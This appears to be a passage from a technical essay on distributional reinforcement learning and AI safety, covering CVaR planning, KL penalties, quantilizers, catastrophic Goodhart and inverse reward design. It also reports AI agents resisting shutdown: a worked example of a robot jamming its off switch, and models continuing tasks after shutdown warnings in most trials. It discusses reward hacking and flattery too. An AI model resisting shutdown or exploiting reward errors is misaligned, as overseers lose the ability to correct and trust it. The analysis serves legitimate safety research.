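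Dabney and colleagues tried maximizing CVaR at 10% on six Atari games. This did much better than maximizing the mean on Asterix and Assault and somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. They suggest that caution may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns points in many games. But they compared average scores, so we can't tell whether the cautious agent had fewer very bad games.

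### Why a cautious plan may not last

In problems with several steps, the plan with the best CVaR at the start may no longer have the best CVaR halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

Suppose there is an even chance that the customer collects the parcel from the depot, which gives a return of 12. Otherwise the robot has to deliver it. The road returns 3, and the lawn returns 6 or 2 with equal probability, as under the averaged reward function. The robot maximizes the average of its worst half of outcomes. Before it knows whether the customer will come, that half is the cases in which it must deliver. In those cases the lawn averages 4 and the road 3, so the best plan is to cross the lawn if the customer doesn't come.

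The customer doesn't come. If the robot now recalculates, the worst half of the lawn's outcomes is 2, which is less than the road's 3, so it takes the road. A robot that always recalculates like this has a CVaR of 3 at the start, when it could have had 4.

One repair is to stick to the original objective, known as static CVaR, and give the agent enough memory to pursue it. It uses another way of writing CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

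CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − Z, 0)] }.

For a fixed threshold b, the agent minimizes its expected shortfall below b. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains that this is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the rewards collected so far and the current discount. The designer then searches over b. In the example, b = 6 is an optimal threshold. After the customer fails to appear, the expected shortfall is 2 on the lawn and 3 on the road, so the robot keeps to its plan.

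Another approach adjusts the risk level as events unfold. When the robot learns that it must deliver, all its remaining outcomes belong to the original worst half, so α should rise from 1/2 to 1. But the usual algorithm for this can miss the optimal policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) cites counterexamples, and proves that in some problems no single policy that takes the risk level as an input is optimal for every starting level.

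A third option is to change the objective by applying the risk measure afresh at every step. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the advantage of this nested approach is that plans stay consistent and the best action depends only on the current state. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), Gagne and Dayan explored consistent alternatives to static CVaR and found substantial risk aversion when they reanalysed people's choices in a two-step task.

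But nested caution accumulates because it is applied at every step, so a designer who asked for the worst half of total returns would get a far more cautious objective than intended. Over ten lawn crossings that each return 6 or 2, the worst half of total returns averages about 35. Taking the worst half at each crossing instead gives 20, a total that occurs only if it rains all ten times, which has a probability of about one in a thousand.

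Without discounting, the entropic measure avoids the problem because past rewards multiply exp(−βZ) by the same factor for every option, so they can't change the ranking. But β is harder to interpret than "the worst tenth of runs".

The simplest way to add caution to C51 or IQN is to choose, at each step, the action whose predicted remaining return has the best CVaR. The Atari experiment with IQN used this method. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods optimize neither the static objective nor the nested one. The agent will often behave more cautiously, but its exact objective is unknown.

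### Return distributions in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes at the end, from a reward model or an automatic check of the answer. The current text and the added token fully determine the next state, so the spread of returns comes from the random sampling of later tokens and from errors in the reward.

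Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the average return at each token. The advantage, which is the actual return minus this prediction, determines whether the token becomes more or less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no second network and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) replaces PPO's single prediction with 200 quantiles per token, averaged over three output heads. It adds seven terms to the quantile loss, and several of them treat the two tails differently. A penalty applies if the predicted variance is above the target's in the lowest tenth or below it in the highest tenth. The idea is that many very low returns are labelling errors, which training should damp, while high returns may point to good answers worth exploring.

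Narrowing the lower tail is different from being cautious about bad outcomes. Although DVPO's full name includes "risk-aware", it averages the 200 quantiles of the advantage before updating the language model, so the model still learns to maximize a mean. If a very low return reflects a real disaster rather than a labelling error, narrowing the tail could hide it.

*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents its method as a successor that predicts the distribution of returns with a flow. The method draws 50 random numbers from a bell curve, and a network conditioned on the text gives each one a velocity that carries it to a predicted return. Training favors paths that are straight and consistent with each other. Further loss terms match the averages of the lowest and highest tenths of the predictions to the training targets and control the shape of both tails.

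Both papers train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on deliberately imperfect rewards. For mathematics and science, they treat the majority vote among five of the model's own answers as correct, though it is sometimes wrong. For dialogue, a reward model trained on labelled customer calls supplies the reward, and GPT-4o grades the results. The first two numeric columns show average accuracy over the same seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

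| Experiment | Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both papers | Before reinforcement learning | 34.6% | 34.6% | 86.3% |
| DVPO paper | GRPO | 35.3% | 35.8% | 28.8% |
| DVPO paper | PPO | 34.7% | 37.3% | 85.2% |
| DVPO paper | DVPO | 39.7% | 39.6% | 86.8% |
| DFPO paper | GRPO | 35.4% | 35.8% | 27.8% |
| DFPO paper | PPO | 34.8% | 37.3% | 61.6% |
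| DFPO paper | DFPO | 39.3% | 40.3% | 87.3% |

On dialogue, the distributional methods mainly prevented performance from falling. They ended within about a point of where they started, while GRPO collapsed and PPO lost about 25 points over the 1,000 training steps of the DFPO experiment.

The gains in mathematics and science look larger, but they depend heavily on one small benchmark. After training on mathematics, DVPO is 5 points ahead of PPO on average, and more than half of that lead comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The tables have no error bars. After training on mathematics, the Reinforce++ baseline scores 36.7% in the first paper and 38.1% in the second, so differences of about a point mean little, including those between DVPO and DFPO, which the second paper's main tables don't compare. The scores on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, are all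 below 6%, although guessing should get about 25%. This suggests an unusual answer format or a problem with the scoring.

The DVPO paper adds the loss terms in stages to separate the effect of predicting a distribution from that of the extra terms. After training on science, the quantile loss alone reaches 36.6%, below PPO's 37.3%, while the full loss reaches 39.6%. Predicting a distribution was therefore not enough to improve on PPO in this experiment, and the improvement came from the assumptions about noise that the other terms encode. The result is also sensitive to tuning, since doubling the risk setting from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the average to 37.4%.

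These experiments measure accuracy under noisy rewards, not the frequency of rare harmful outputs. Random errors widen the return distribution, and a method can try to trim them. But if the majority vote settles on the same wrong answer every time, that answer has a high return with hardly any spread, so this systematic error can't be detected from the distribution. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that mis-specified supervision can still degrade DVPO's performance.

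### What the safety claim covers

These methods can support only a narrow claim. If an agent predicts its return distribution accurately and plans consistently for a risk measure such as CVaR, its worst runs will on average be no worse than those of an agent that maximizes the mean, and often better. In practice, this means rare disasters are fewer or milder, but the average return is usually lower. The given reward function determines which runs count as "worst" and which outcomes count as disasters.

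Suppose the delivery robot is certain that reward function 1, which has no penalty for lawn damage, is correct. The lawn returns 12 or 8, the worst half averages 8, and the road returns 3. The cautious robot crosses the lawn, and lowering α doesn't change that, because even the lawn's worst outcome beats the road. But if reward function 2 is right, crossing returns 0 or −4, with an expected return of −2, so the road would have been better by 5. More crossings won't reveal the error as long as reward function 1 supplies the rewards, because the robot will keep observing returns of 12 and 8, as it predicted.

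Caution can even cause the damage. Suppose traffic makes the road return 22 or 0 with equal probability, for a mean of 11. A robot that maximizes the mean takes the road, since the lawn averages only 10. A robot that maximizes the average of its worst half of outcomes drives over the lawn, since that average is 8 for the lawn and 0 for the road. CVaR gives some protection against errors in the transition probabilities, such as an underestimated chance of rain, but not against errors in the reward function, such as the missing penalty.

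The second limit applies even when the reward function is right. A cautious choice depends on the tail of the distribution, where the agent has the least data and the algorithms are least precise. Suppose the robot drives through a greenhouse on one lawn crossing in a thousand, for a return of −10,000. The true mean return of a crossing is then about 0 instead of 10, and the worst half of crossings averages about −12. Either figure is a good reason to take the road.

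QR-DQN with 200 quantiles could miss the crash. Its lowest quantile is at 0.25%, but the crash has a probability of only 0.1%, so under the plain quantile rule even perfect estimates would include only returns of 12 and 8. The robot would compute a mean of 10 and an average of 8 over the worst half of outcomes, so it would cross. An ordinary agent with an accurate average would have stayed on the road, which makes the distributional agent more dangerous in this case. Dabney and colleagues note that more quantiles make QR-DQN better at distinguishing such low-probability events.

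C51 has a different weakness. It moves any return outside its grid to the nearest end, so on a grid from −20 to 20, the crash counts as −20 and lowers the mean by only about 0.03. IQN has no lowest rank, but if it trains on eight random ranks per update, fewer than 1% of updates include a rank below 0.1%. Its predictions below that rank depend mostly on what the network has learned at higher ranks.

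A finer grid or more quantiles can't help predict a crash that is missing from the data. If about one crossing in a thousand ends in a crash, there is a 37% chance that a thousand crossings include none, and it takes about 3,000 crossings to have a 95% chance of at least one. A robot that learns purely by trial and error has to crash through the greenhouse at least once before it can predict that outcome.

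## Distributions over actions: choosing at random on purpose

The robot in the greenhouse example had to predict the crash to avoid it. A designer can instead keep the robot close to the habits of a trusted driver, so that it seldom goes near the greenhouse, whether or not it can predict what would happen there. The most common way of doing this makes the best policy random.

### The soft-optimal policy

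The designer subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref. If β is the strength of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same objective, up to a constant factor, for language models. Here the reference is typically the model before reinforcement learning, and an action can be a whole response. The penalty is meant to keep the model's language fluent and to prevent reward hacking, where the model scores well in ways nobody intended.

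To find the best policy, define

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / W,

where W = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log W. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log W − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π\*. So the soft-optimal policy π\* is the unique best policy.

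Under the averaged reward function, the delivery robot gets a reward of 4 for crossing the lawn and 3 for taking the road. With a fair coin as the reference and β = 1, the soft-optimal policy crosses with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 0.73. It scores 3.62 on the objective, compared with 3.5 for flipping the coin and 3.31 for always crossing. With β = 10 the probability falls to 0.52, and with β = 0.1 the robot crosses almost every time.

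The reference matters as much as the penalty. If the trusted driver crosses on 1% of trips, the soft-optimal robot with β = 1 crosses on 2.7%. If the driver never crosses, neither does the robot, whatever the reward. Actions with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference, so the robot also copies the driver's arbitrary habits.

In practice, a reference that gives an action a tiny probability can be nearly as restrictive as one that rules it out. Clay and colleagues rewarded language models for producing a particular film quote. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that initially produced the quote about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% did not. They also found that partial credit for near misses can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. Rewards that give partial credit for dangerous behaviour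 are therefore a greater concern for a designer who relies on the reference to keep that behaviour rare.

### Randomness and doubt

An agent can have a random policy without being unsure of its objective. The robot that crosses with probability 0.73 may be unsure, because it gives each of the two reward functions a probability of 1/2. If the owner tells it that the penalty for damage is exactly 6, that doubt is gone, but the lawn is still worth 4 and the robot still crosses with probability 0.73.

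This is because the reward belief enters the formula only through the expected reward, and the rest of the randomness comes from the reference and from β, which the designer chose. Two robots with identical beliefs but different values of β cross at different rates. A robot that knows the lawn and the road are worth exactly the same flips a fair coin, and so does a robot that gives reward function 2 a probability of 7/12, because it expects the same reward from both.

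A change in belief alters the policy if it changes the expected reward. The robot crosses with probability 0.999 if it learns that damage carries no penalty, and with probability 0.007 if it learns that the penalty is 12. But nobody could recover the belief from the policy, even if they knew β and the reference, because many beliefs give the same expected reward.

### Matching a target distribution

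The rewritten objective shows that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from a target distribution, π\*. Distribution-matching methods make this target explicit. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, argue that methods such as PPO and GRPO tend to settle on one dominant kind of solution and neglect other valid ones, a failure known as mode collapse. FlowRL trains a language model with the loss

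(log W + log π(y) − r(y)/β − log π_ref(y))²

for each sampled response y. Summing over all possible responses to find W is impossible, so a small extra network estimates log W from the prompt. If the loss is zero for every response, the model is the soft-optimal policy. (The paper's β multiplies the reward, so its setting of 15 corresponds to a β of 1/15 here.)

GRPO with its usual KL penalty has a target of the same kind, so "matching a distribution" and "maximizing reward" differ less than the names suggest. To keep training stable on responses of up to 8,000 tokens, FlowRL also modifies the formula by dividing both log-probabilities by the response length, |y|. A zero loss then requires π(y)/π_ref(y) to equal (exp(r(y)/β)/W)^|y|. For two 1,000-token responses, a difference in reward affects their log-probability ratio a thousand times as much as it does in the soft-optimal policy. Taken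 literally, that target is close to plain reward maximization, except that equally rewarded responses of the same length keep their relative probabilities from the reference.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The larger model averaged 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. On programming, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 1,549 with FlowRL and 1,403 with PPO. GPT-4o-mini rated the variety of solutions to competition problems, and FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO.

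These gains are uneven. On one of the six benchmarks, AMC 2023, FlowRL did worse than both PPO and GRPO at both model sizes. GRPO also looks like a weak baseline, since it lowered the larger model's score on another benchmark, Minerva, from 27% to 19%. The choice of target can't be the only reason for the results, because when the researchers removed a correction for responses sampled from an older version of the model, FlowRL's average on the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below every baseline.

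FlowRL minimizes the "reverse" divergence, KL(π‖π\*). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to FlowRL, attributes mode collapse to the reverse divergence and proposes distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which approximates the "forward" divergence, KL(π\*‖π). The order matters, as with the robot's coin flip. If the target is split evenly between two options, a policy that uses only one has a small reverse divergence but an infinite forward one. Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals π\*, so the choice matters only when training stops short of it.

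For each group of responses to the same prompt, DMPO gives every response a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the response's reward and α is a temperature. With α = 1, two responses with rewards 1 and 0 get shares of 0.73 and 0.27. DMPO computes the model's own shares from its length-averaged log-probabilities and adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to GRPO's loss. This can preserve variety in the model's responses, but it can't bring back a kind of solution that the model never samples, because that solution gets no share.

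The main test used ten hard optimization problems presented as images, such as finding a short tour through many cities. Solutions were scored by quality ratio, which compares each one with a heuristic solver's and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO reached 43.1%, against 38.9% for FlowRL and 38.4% for GRPO. The matching term without GRPO's loss scored 38.5%, so the improvement needed both. The evidence that variety caused the improvement is indirect, because Li and colleagues infer exploration from solution quality. They also report that DMPO's policy had lower entropy, meaning less randomness, than GRPO's.

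Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, instead attribute mode collapse to sampling noise. If rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an ideal training step multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, which preserves their variety. Real steps use a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise accumulates. Suppose a policy chooses evenly between two equally good roads, and a noisy step moves the probability of the first to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. The probability is unchanged on average, but the entropy drops from 1 bit to 0.97 either way. Huang and colleagues prove that, under a concavity condition, expected entropy falls in this way even when every answer gets the same reward.

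This explanation fits all-or-nothing rewards better than the one in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which assumes that pure reward maximization targets a single best response. When many answers are correct, they all tie for best. The explanation also implies that a model can become almost deterministic without having learned that one answer is better than another. Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that limits drift among the correct answers while leaving the model freer to raise its success rate.

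### Do moral questions need varied answers?

Moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers, so they seem a natural use for distribution matching. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who include FlowRL's lead author, tested this idea in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (March 2026). They used MoReBench, a benchmark in which experts wrote a rubric for each moral scenario. One part has everyday dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a particular ethical theory. During training, a small judge model that had learned from GPT-5's verdicts applied the rubrics. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the dilemmas and 69% on the theory part.

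DAPO, a reward-maximizing variant of GRPO, ranked first on both parts with both models tested. The table lists these results alongside the mathematics averages from the two earlier papers.

| Test | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B (FlowRL paper) | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | FlowRL |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B (FlowRL paper) | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% | FlowRL |
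| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (DMPO paper) | – | 42.5% | 40.2% | DMPO, 44.5% |
| Moral dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | DAPO, 0.67 |
| Moral dilemmas, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.61 | DAPO, 0.69 |
| Ethical theories, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | DAPO, 0.76 |
| Ethical theories, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.72 | DAPO, 0.74 |

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in all four moral tests, so the study doesn't show that distribution matching is harmful, only that a good reward maximizer can perform well without it. In the mathematics tests, each paper's own method scores highest, and FlowRL scores below GRPO when other researchers run the comparison.

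Zhang and colleagues also mapped 500 high-scoring responses per question by meaning. In the six cases they show, good mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while good moral answers formed only one. In one scenario, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Responses from three training methods, including FlowRL, all described the situation, weighed the pros and cons, and made a decision. They reached much the same compromise, which was to write an honest but constructive review and speak to the brand privately.

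This result may reflect the rubrics more than morality, because a rubric that awards points for naming stakeholders and weighing both sides will favour responses that do so. The study reports the score of a single response and the average score of eight, and neither gives credit for defending different positions across the eight. So the result supports only the conclusion that maximizing these rubric scores doesn't require a diversity-seeking method. It doesn't settle whether a model should offer people a range of moral views. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one distribution-matching method and that researchers don't agree on what "diversity" means.

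### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

The case for random action as a safety measure does not depend on these benchmark scores. One argument is that an agent that samples from trusted behaviour can't depart very far from it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced a proposal of this kind by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor for a 2016 workshop. Her motivating example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

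Taylor's quantilizer uses a reward function, which may be wrong, to rank the actions in a reference distribution. It then samples from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the reference. If the reference distribution is what a trusted driver might do, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses at random among the highest-ranked 1% of those actions.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to prove. Restricting a distribution to a fraction q of its probability multiplies the probabilities that remain by 1/q and sets the others to zero, so π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be any cost, including one that the designer never thought of. Then

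Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference's.

Suppose the trusted driver goes through the greenhouse on one trip in a million, causing 10,000 units of damage, so the expected damage is 0.01 per trip. The robot's reward function omits the damage and ranks the greenhouse as the best shortcut. A maximizer drives through it on every trip, causing 10,000 units of damage each time. A quantilizer with q = 1% does so on one trip in ten thousand, so its expected damage is 1 per trip. That is exactly 1/q = 100 times the driver's expected damage, the most the bound allows, so the bound can't be improved in general.

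The quantilizer also gets the most reward possible under this kind of guarantee. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as in the reference, a policy collects the most reward by raising the probabilities of the highest-ranked actions to that limit first, as the quantilizer does.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the reference. If the driver's expected cost is already high, the bound is higher still, because it is a multiple of that cost. If the task requires a plan that the driver would come up with once in a billion tries, q has to be about one in a billion, and the bound permits about a billion times the driver's expected cost. A new kind of task may have no trusted reference.

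The proof also assumes that an action does the same amount of harm each time, however often the robot takes it. Crossing a lawn once a month may do no harm, while crossing it every day kills the grass. The robot also has to sample whole plans rather than individual steps. If it applies the rule with q = 10% at each of ten street corners, it can be up to ten billion times as likely as the driver to take a bad route.

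### When a KL penalty limits reward hacking

The second safety claim is that a KL penalty limits how far an agent exploits errors in its reward function. But the KL divergence is an average, so it doesn't cap how much more likely any single action can become. If the divergence is limited to 0.1, the robot can still go through the greenhouse on about 1.2% of trips, for an expected cost of about 120. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.905 and an expected cost of at most 0.011.

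Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly this can go wrong. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. What matters is how quickly very large errors become rare under the reference policy. The error is heavy-tailed if

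exp(tx) · Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has a mean reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. One such policy raises the probability of exceeding a huge threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean. For example, if the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference, then with c = 10 and t = 1,000,000 the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 responses instead of once in a trillion. Its mean reward rises by about 20, while its divergence from the reference is only 0.00015.

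With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same manoeuvre adds about 10 to the reward but also has a divergence of about 10. Moving the threshold further out doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that a bounded divergence means a bounded gain in reward, and that the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero.

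The heavy-tailed policy almost always does what the reference does, so if V is light-tailed, the policy's average true utility is no better than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A stronger penalty doesn't help. When the tail is heavy, the normalizer W in the soft-optimal formula is infinite for every β, so the soft-optimal policy doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum.

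The penalty works if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the soft-optimal policy's true utility then grows without limit as β goes to zero. This happens because exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so the policy shifts towards high V just as it would if there were no error. If V and X are both normally distributed with variance 1, for example, average true utility rises by 1/β.

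Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. If V and X are jointly normal, average utility changes by (Var(V) + Cov(V,X))/β. If a reward model overrates flattery and flattering answers tend to be less useful, the covariance is negative. When it is larger in magnitude than Var(V), relaxing the penalty makes the answers worse, even though the tails are light.

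To see which case applies, the researchers examined two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. If the best sequence they found made up 1% of responses, the mean reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

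Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore not a danger for these two models, assuming that light-tailed rewards indicate light-tailed errors, as they usually do. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and rewards from other sources could behave differently, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. Capping the reward removes the problem. Even without a cap, a model can score highly in ways other than low-divergence hacking, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase reward and divergence together. They also conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

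Heavy-tailed errors can also make a quantilizer ineffective. Keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold is quantilization, and Kwa and colleagues analyse this case too. If the errors are independent of V and their tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, average true utility returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises, because the best-scoring responses are then mostly those with the largest errors. Taylor's bound still limits the harm.

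### No preference about when to stop

The third claim is about whether an agent will resist being switched off. An agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to prevent its shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) try to remove that reason by training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs. The agent should still prefer better outcomes among runs of the same length, such as collecting three coins rather than two.

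Preference is defined here only in terms of behaviour, with no claim about an inner state. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Random choice is therefore evidence of a lack of preference.

Lacking a preference in this sense is different from rating two options as equal. An agent that rated a short run and a long run equally would choose the long run if it gained one extra coin. The agents that Thornley and colleagues want would still choose at random between the two, although they would always take a long run with the extra coin over a long run without it. No single utility scale can represent such preferences, because the agents rank short runs and long runs separately.

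The reward function that teaches this is called DReST, for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays a series of runs in the same small world. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. The more often the agent has chosen a length, the less it earns there.

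In a series of 64 runs with two lengths and λ = 0.9, where the agent always collects everything available, always choosing the longer run earns about 19 in total, while flipping a fair coin each time earns about 67 on average. An agent that could count the runs would earn about 102 by choosing one length for the first 32 and the other for the rest. Training prevents this by making the runs look identical, so the agent can vary its choice only by randomizing. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under this reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

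In the main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a four-step run and a coin worth 3 in an eight-step run. Agents trained with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, collecting the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't. They took about as long as the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins.

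The method also tolerates mistakes in m. In a separate test without this divisor, one coin was worth 1 and the other was worth anything from 0.01 to 100. When the second coin's value was between 0.1 and 10, the entropy of the agent's choice of length stayed above half a bit, so the agent picked its less frequent length at least 11% of the time.

Choosing at random whether to allow shutdown would be a poor safety feature. Thornley and colleagues expect deployed agents to do better than that, because their actions will mostly change the probability of shutdown instead of determining whether it happens. Suppose a robot will get a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off, each with probability 50%. Jamming the switch reduces its reward by 1 in either case and lowers the probability of shutdown to 10%. A robot that maximizes its mean reward jams the switch, because that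 raises the mean from 5 to 8. A soft-optimal robot with β = 1 and a fair coin as its reference jams it 95% of the time, so randomness alone doesn't prevent jamming. But a robot that compares only runs of equal length leaves the switch alone, because jamming would give it 9 instead of 10 if it keeps running and −1 instead of 0 if it is switched off.

This argument doesn't depend on the reward function being right or, unlike the argument from deference, on the agent doubting its objective. It does assume that the agent must give something up to resist shutdown, since an agent without a preference has no reason to turn down a chance to change the odds if it loses nothing by doing so. It also assumes that an agent trained to choose at random will refuse to give something up to change the odds. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent would defeat itself if it let a coin decide and then gave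 something up to bias the coin, and that training would probably remove such a habit. They call this argument somewhat speculative. They leave for future work testing it on buttons that only sometimes delay shutdown and replacing their lookup-table agents with neural networks.

The method also reduces performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that research on shutdown has produced solutions with a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Thornley and colleagues call their method's tax small, but they measure it in training time, and their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length. In the main example, a DReST agent collects coins worth 2.5 per run on average, while an ordinary agent collects 3.

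Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how readily agents would otherwise resist shutdown. Thorstad finds the evidence limited. In the largest experiment he discusses, the three most capable of thirteen models kept working on their task after a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. But in a follow-up on three leading models, telling the models how to comply or why the shutdown was happening eliminated the resistance.

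## Distributions over reward functions: not knowing which objective is right

Thornley and colleagues want agents to accept shutdown without doubting their objective. An older proposal instead makes the robot unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let someone who knows better switch it off. How well this works depends on how the robot forms its beliefs about the reward function.

### Learning from what people choose

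To learn from people's choices, a robot needs a prior over reward functions and a model of how people choose if a given function is right. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Under reward function R, a person picks option a with probability

P(a | R) = exp(V_R(a)/β) / Σ exp(V_R(b)/β),

where V_R(a) is the value of a under R, and the sum runs over all the options b. Better options are exponentially more likely. The soft-optimal policy with an even reference has the same form, but here the formula describes a person, and a larger β means that the robot expects that person to slip up more often.

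Suppose the delivery robot sees the lawn owner's daughter, who knows the right reward function, carry a parcel by the road. The road is worth 3 to her under both functions, and the lawn is worth 10 under reward function 1 and −2 under reward function 2. With β = 5, she would take the road with probability 0.20 under reward function 1 and 0.73 under reward function 2. The robot's prior is 1/2 for each, so by Bayes' rule its posterior probability for reward function 2 is

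0.73 / (0.73 + 0.20) = 0.79.

Crossing the lawn is now worth only about 0.6 on average, down from 4, so the robot takes the road too.

The result depends heavily on the β the robot assumes. With β = 1, the posterior is 0.999, so the robot is almost certain after one observation. With β = 50, the posterior is 0.53 and the robot still crosses. A robot will become certain too soon if it overrates people's reliability and will ignore them if it underrates their reliability.

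### Treating a written reward function as evidence

Designers write the reward function for most robots, rather than having the robot infer it from behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the robot should treat even a written function as evidence about the intended one. Designers test a reward function in particular environments, and it is informative only about those environments.

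Suppose the robot's designer wrote reward function 1, which has no penalty for lawn damage, and tested the robot in a district without lawns. Reward function 2 would have produced the same behaviour there. The robot therefore learns nothing about lawns from the designer's choice, and if its prior was 1/2 for each function, it stays at 1/2.

Formally, the model assumes that a designer whose true objective is R writes the function R̃ with a probability proportional to

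exp( E[V_R(behaviour that R̃ produces in the test environment)] / β ).

If the test district had contained lawns, a robot given reward function 1 would have crossed them, for an average return of 10 if that function was right and −2 if reward function 2 was. Suppose the designer could have written either function and β is 5. (The paper multiplies by its β instead of dividing.) The robot's probability that reward function 1 is right would then rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

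This calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many possible reward functions. To make the probabilities add up to 1, the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every function the designer could have written, which means solving a planning problem for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One uses a random sample of the functions. The other works out how the written function would make the robot behave in the test environment, and treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it several times. This second method uses more demonstrations when the robot assumes a more competent designer.

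"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then faces maps that also contain 5% lava, which the designer never considered. In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for lava, but the designer's reward function gives it an arbitrary weight. Another version models reward hacking. Two sensors always agree on the designer's map, but on the new maps one registers lava as the target and the other registers it as grass. The hardest versions have no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer either fits a reward directly to those numbers or first trains a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and target.

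Robots that treated the written reward function as evidence about the right objective drove onto lava less often than robots that took it literally. This was also true when the robot had no lava indicator and the designer fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target before the robot evaluated it.

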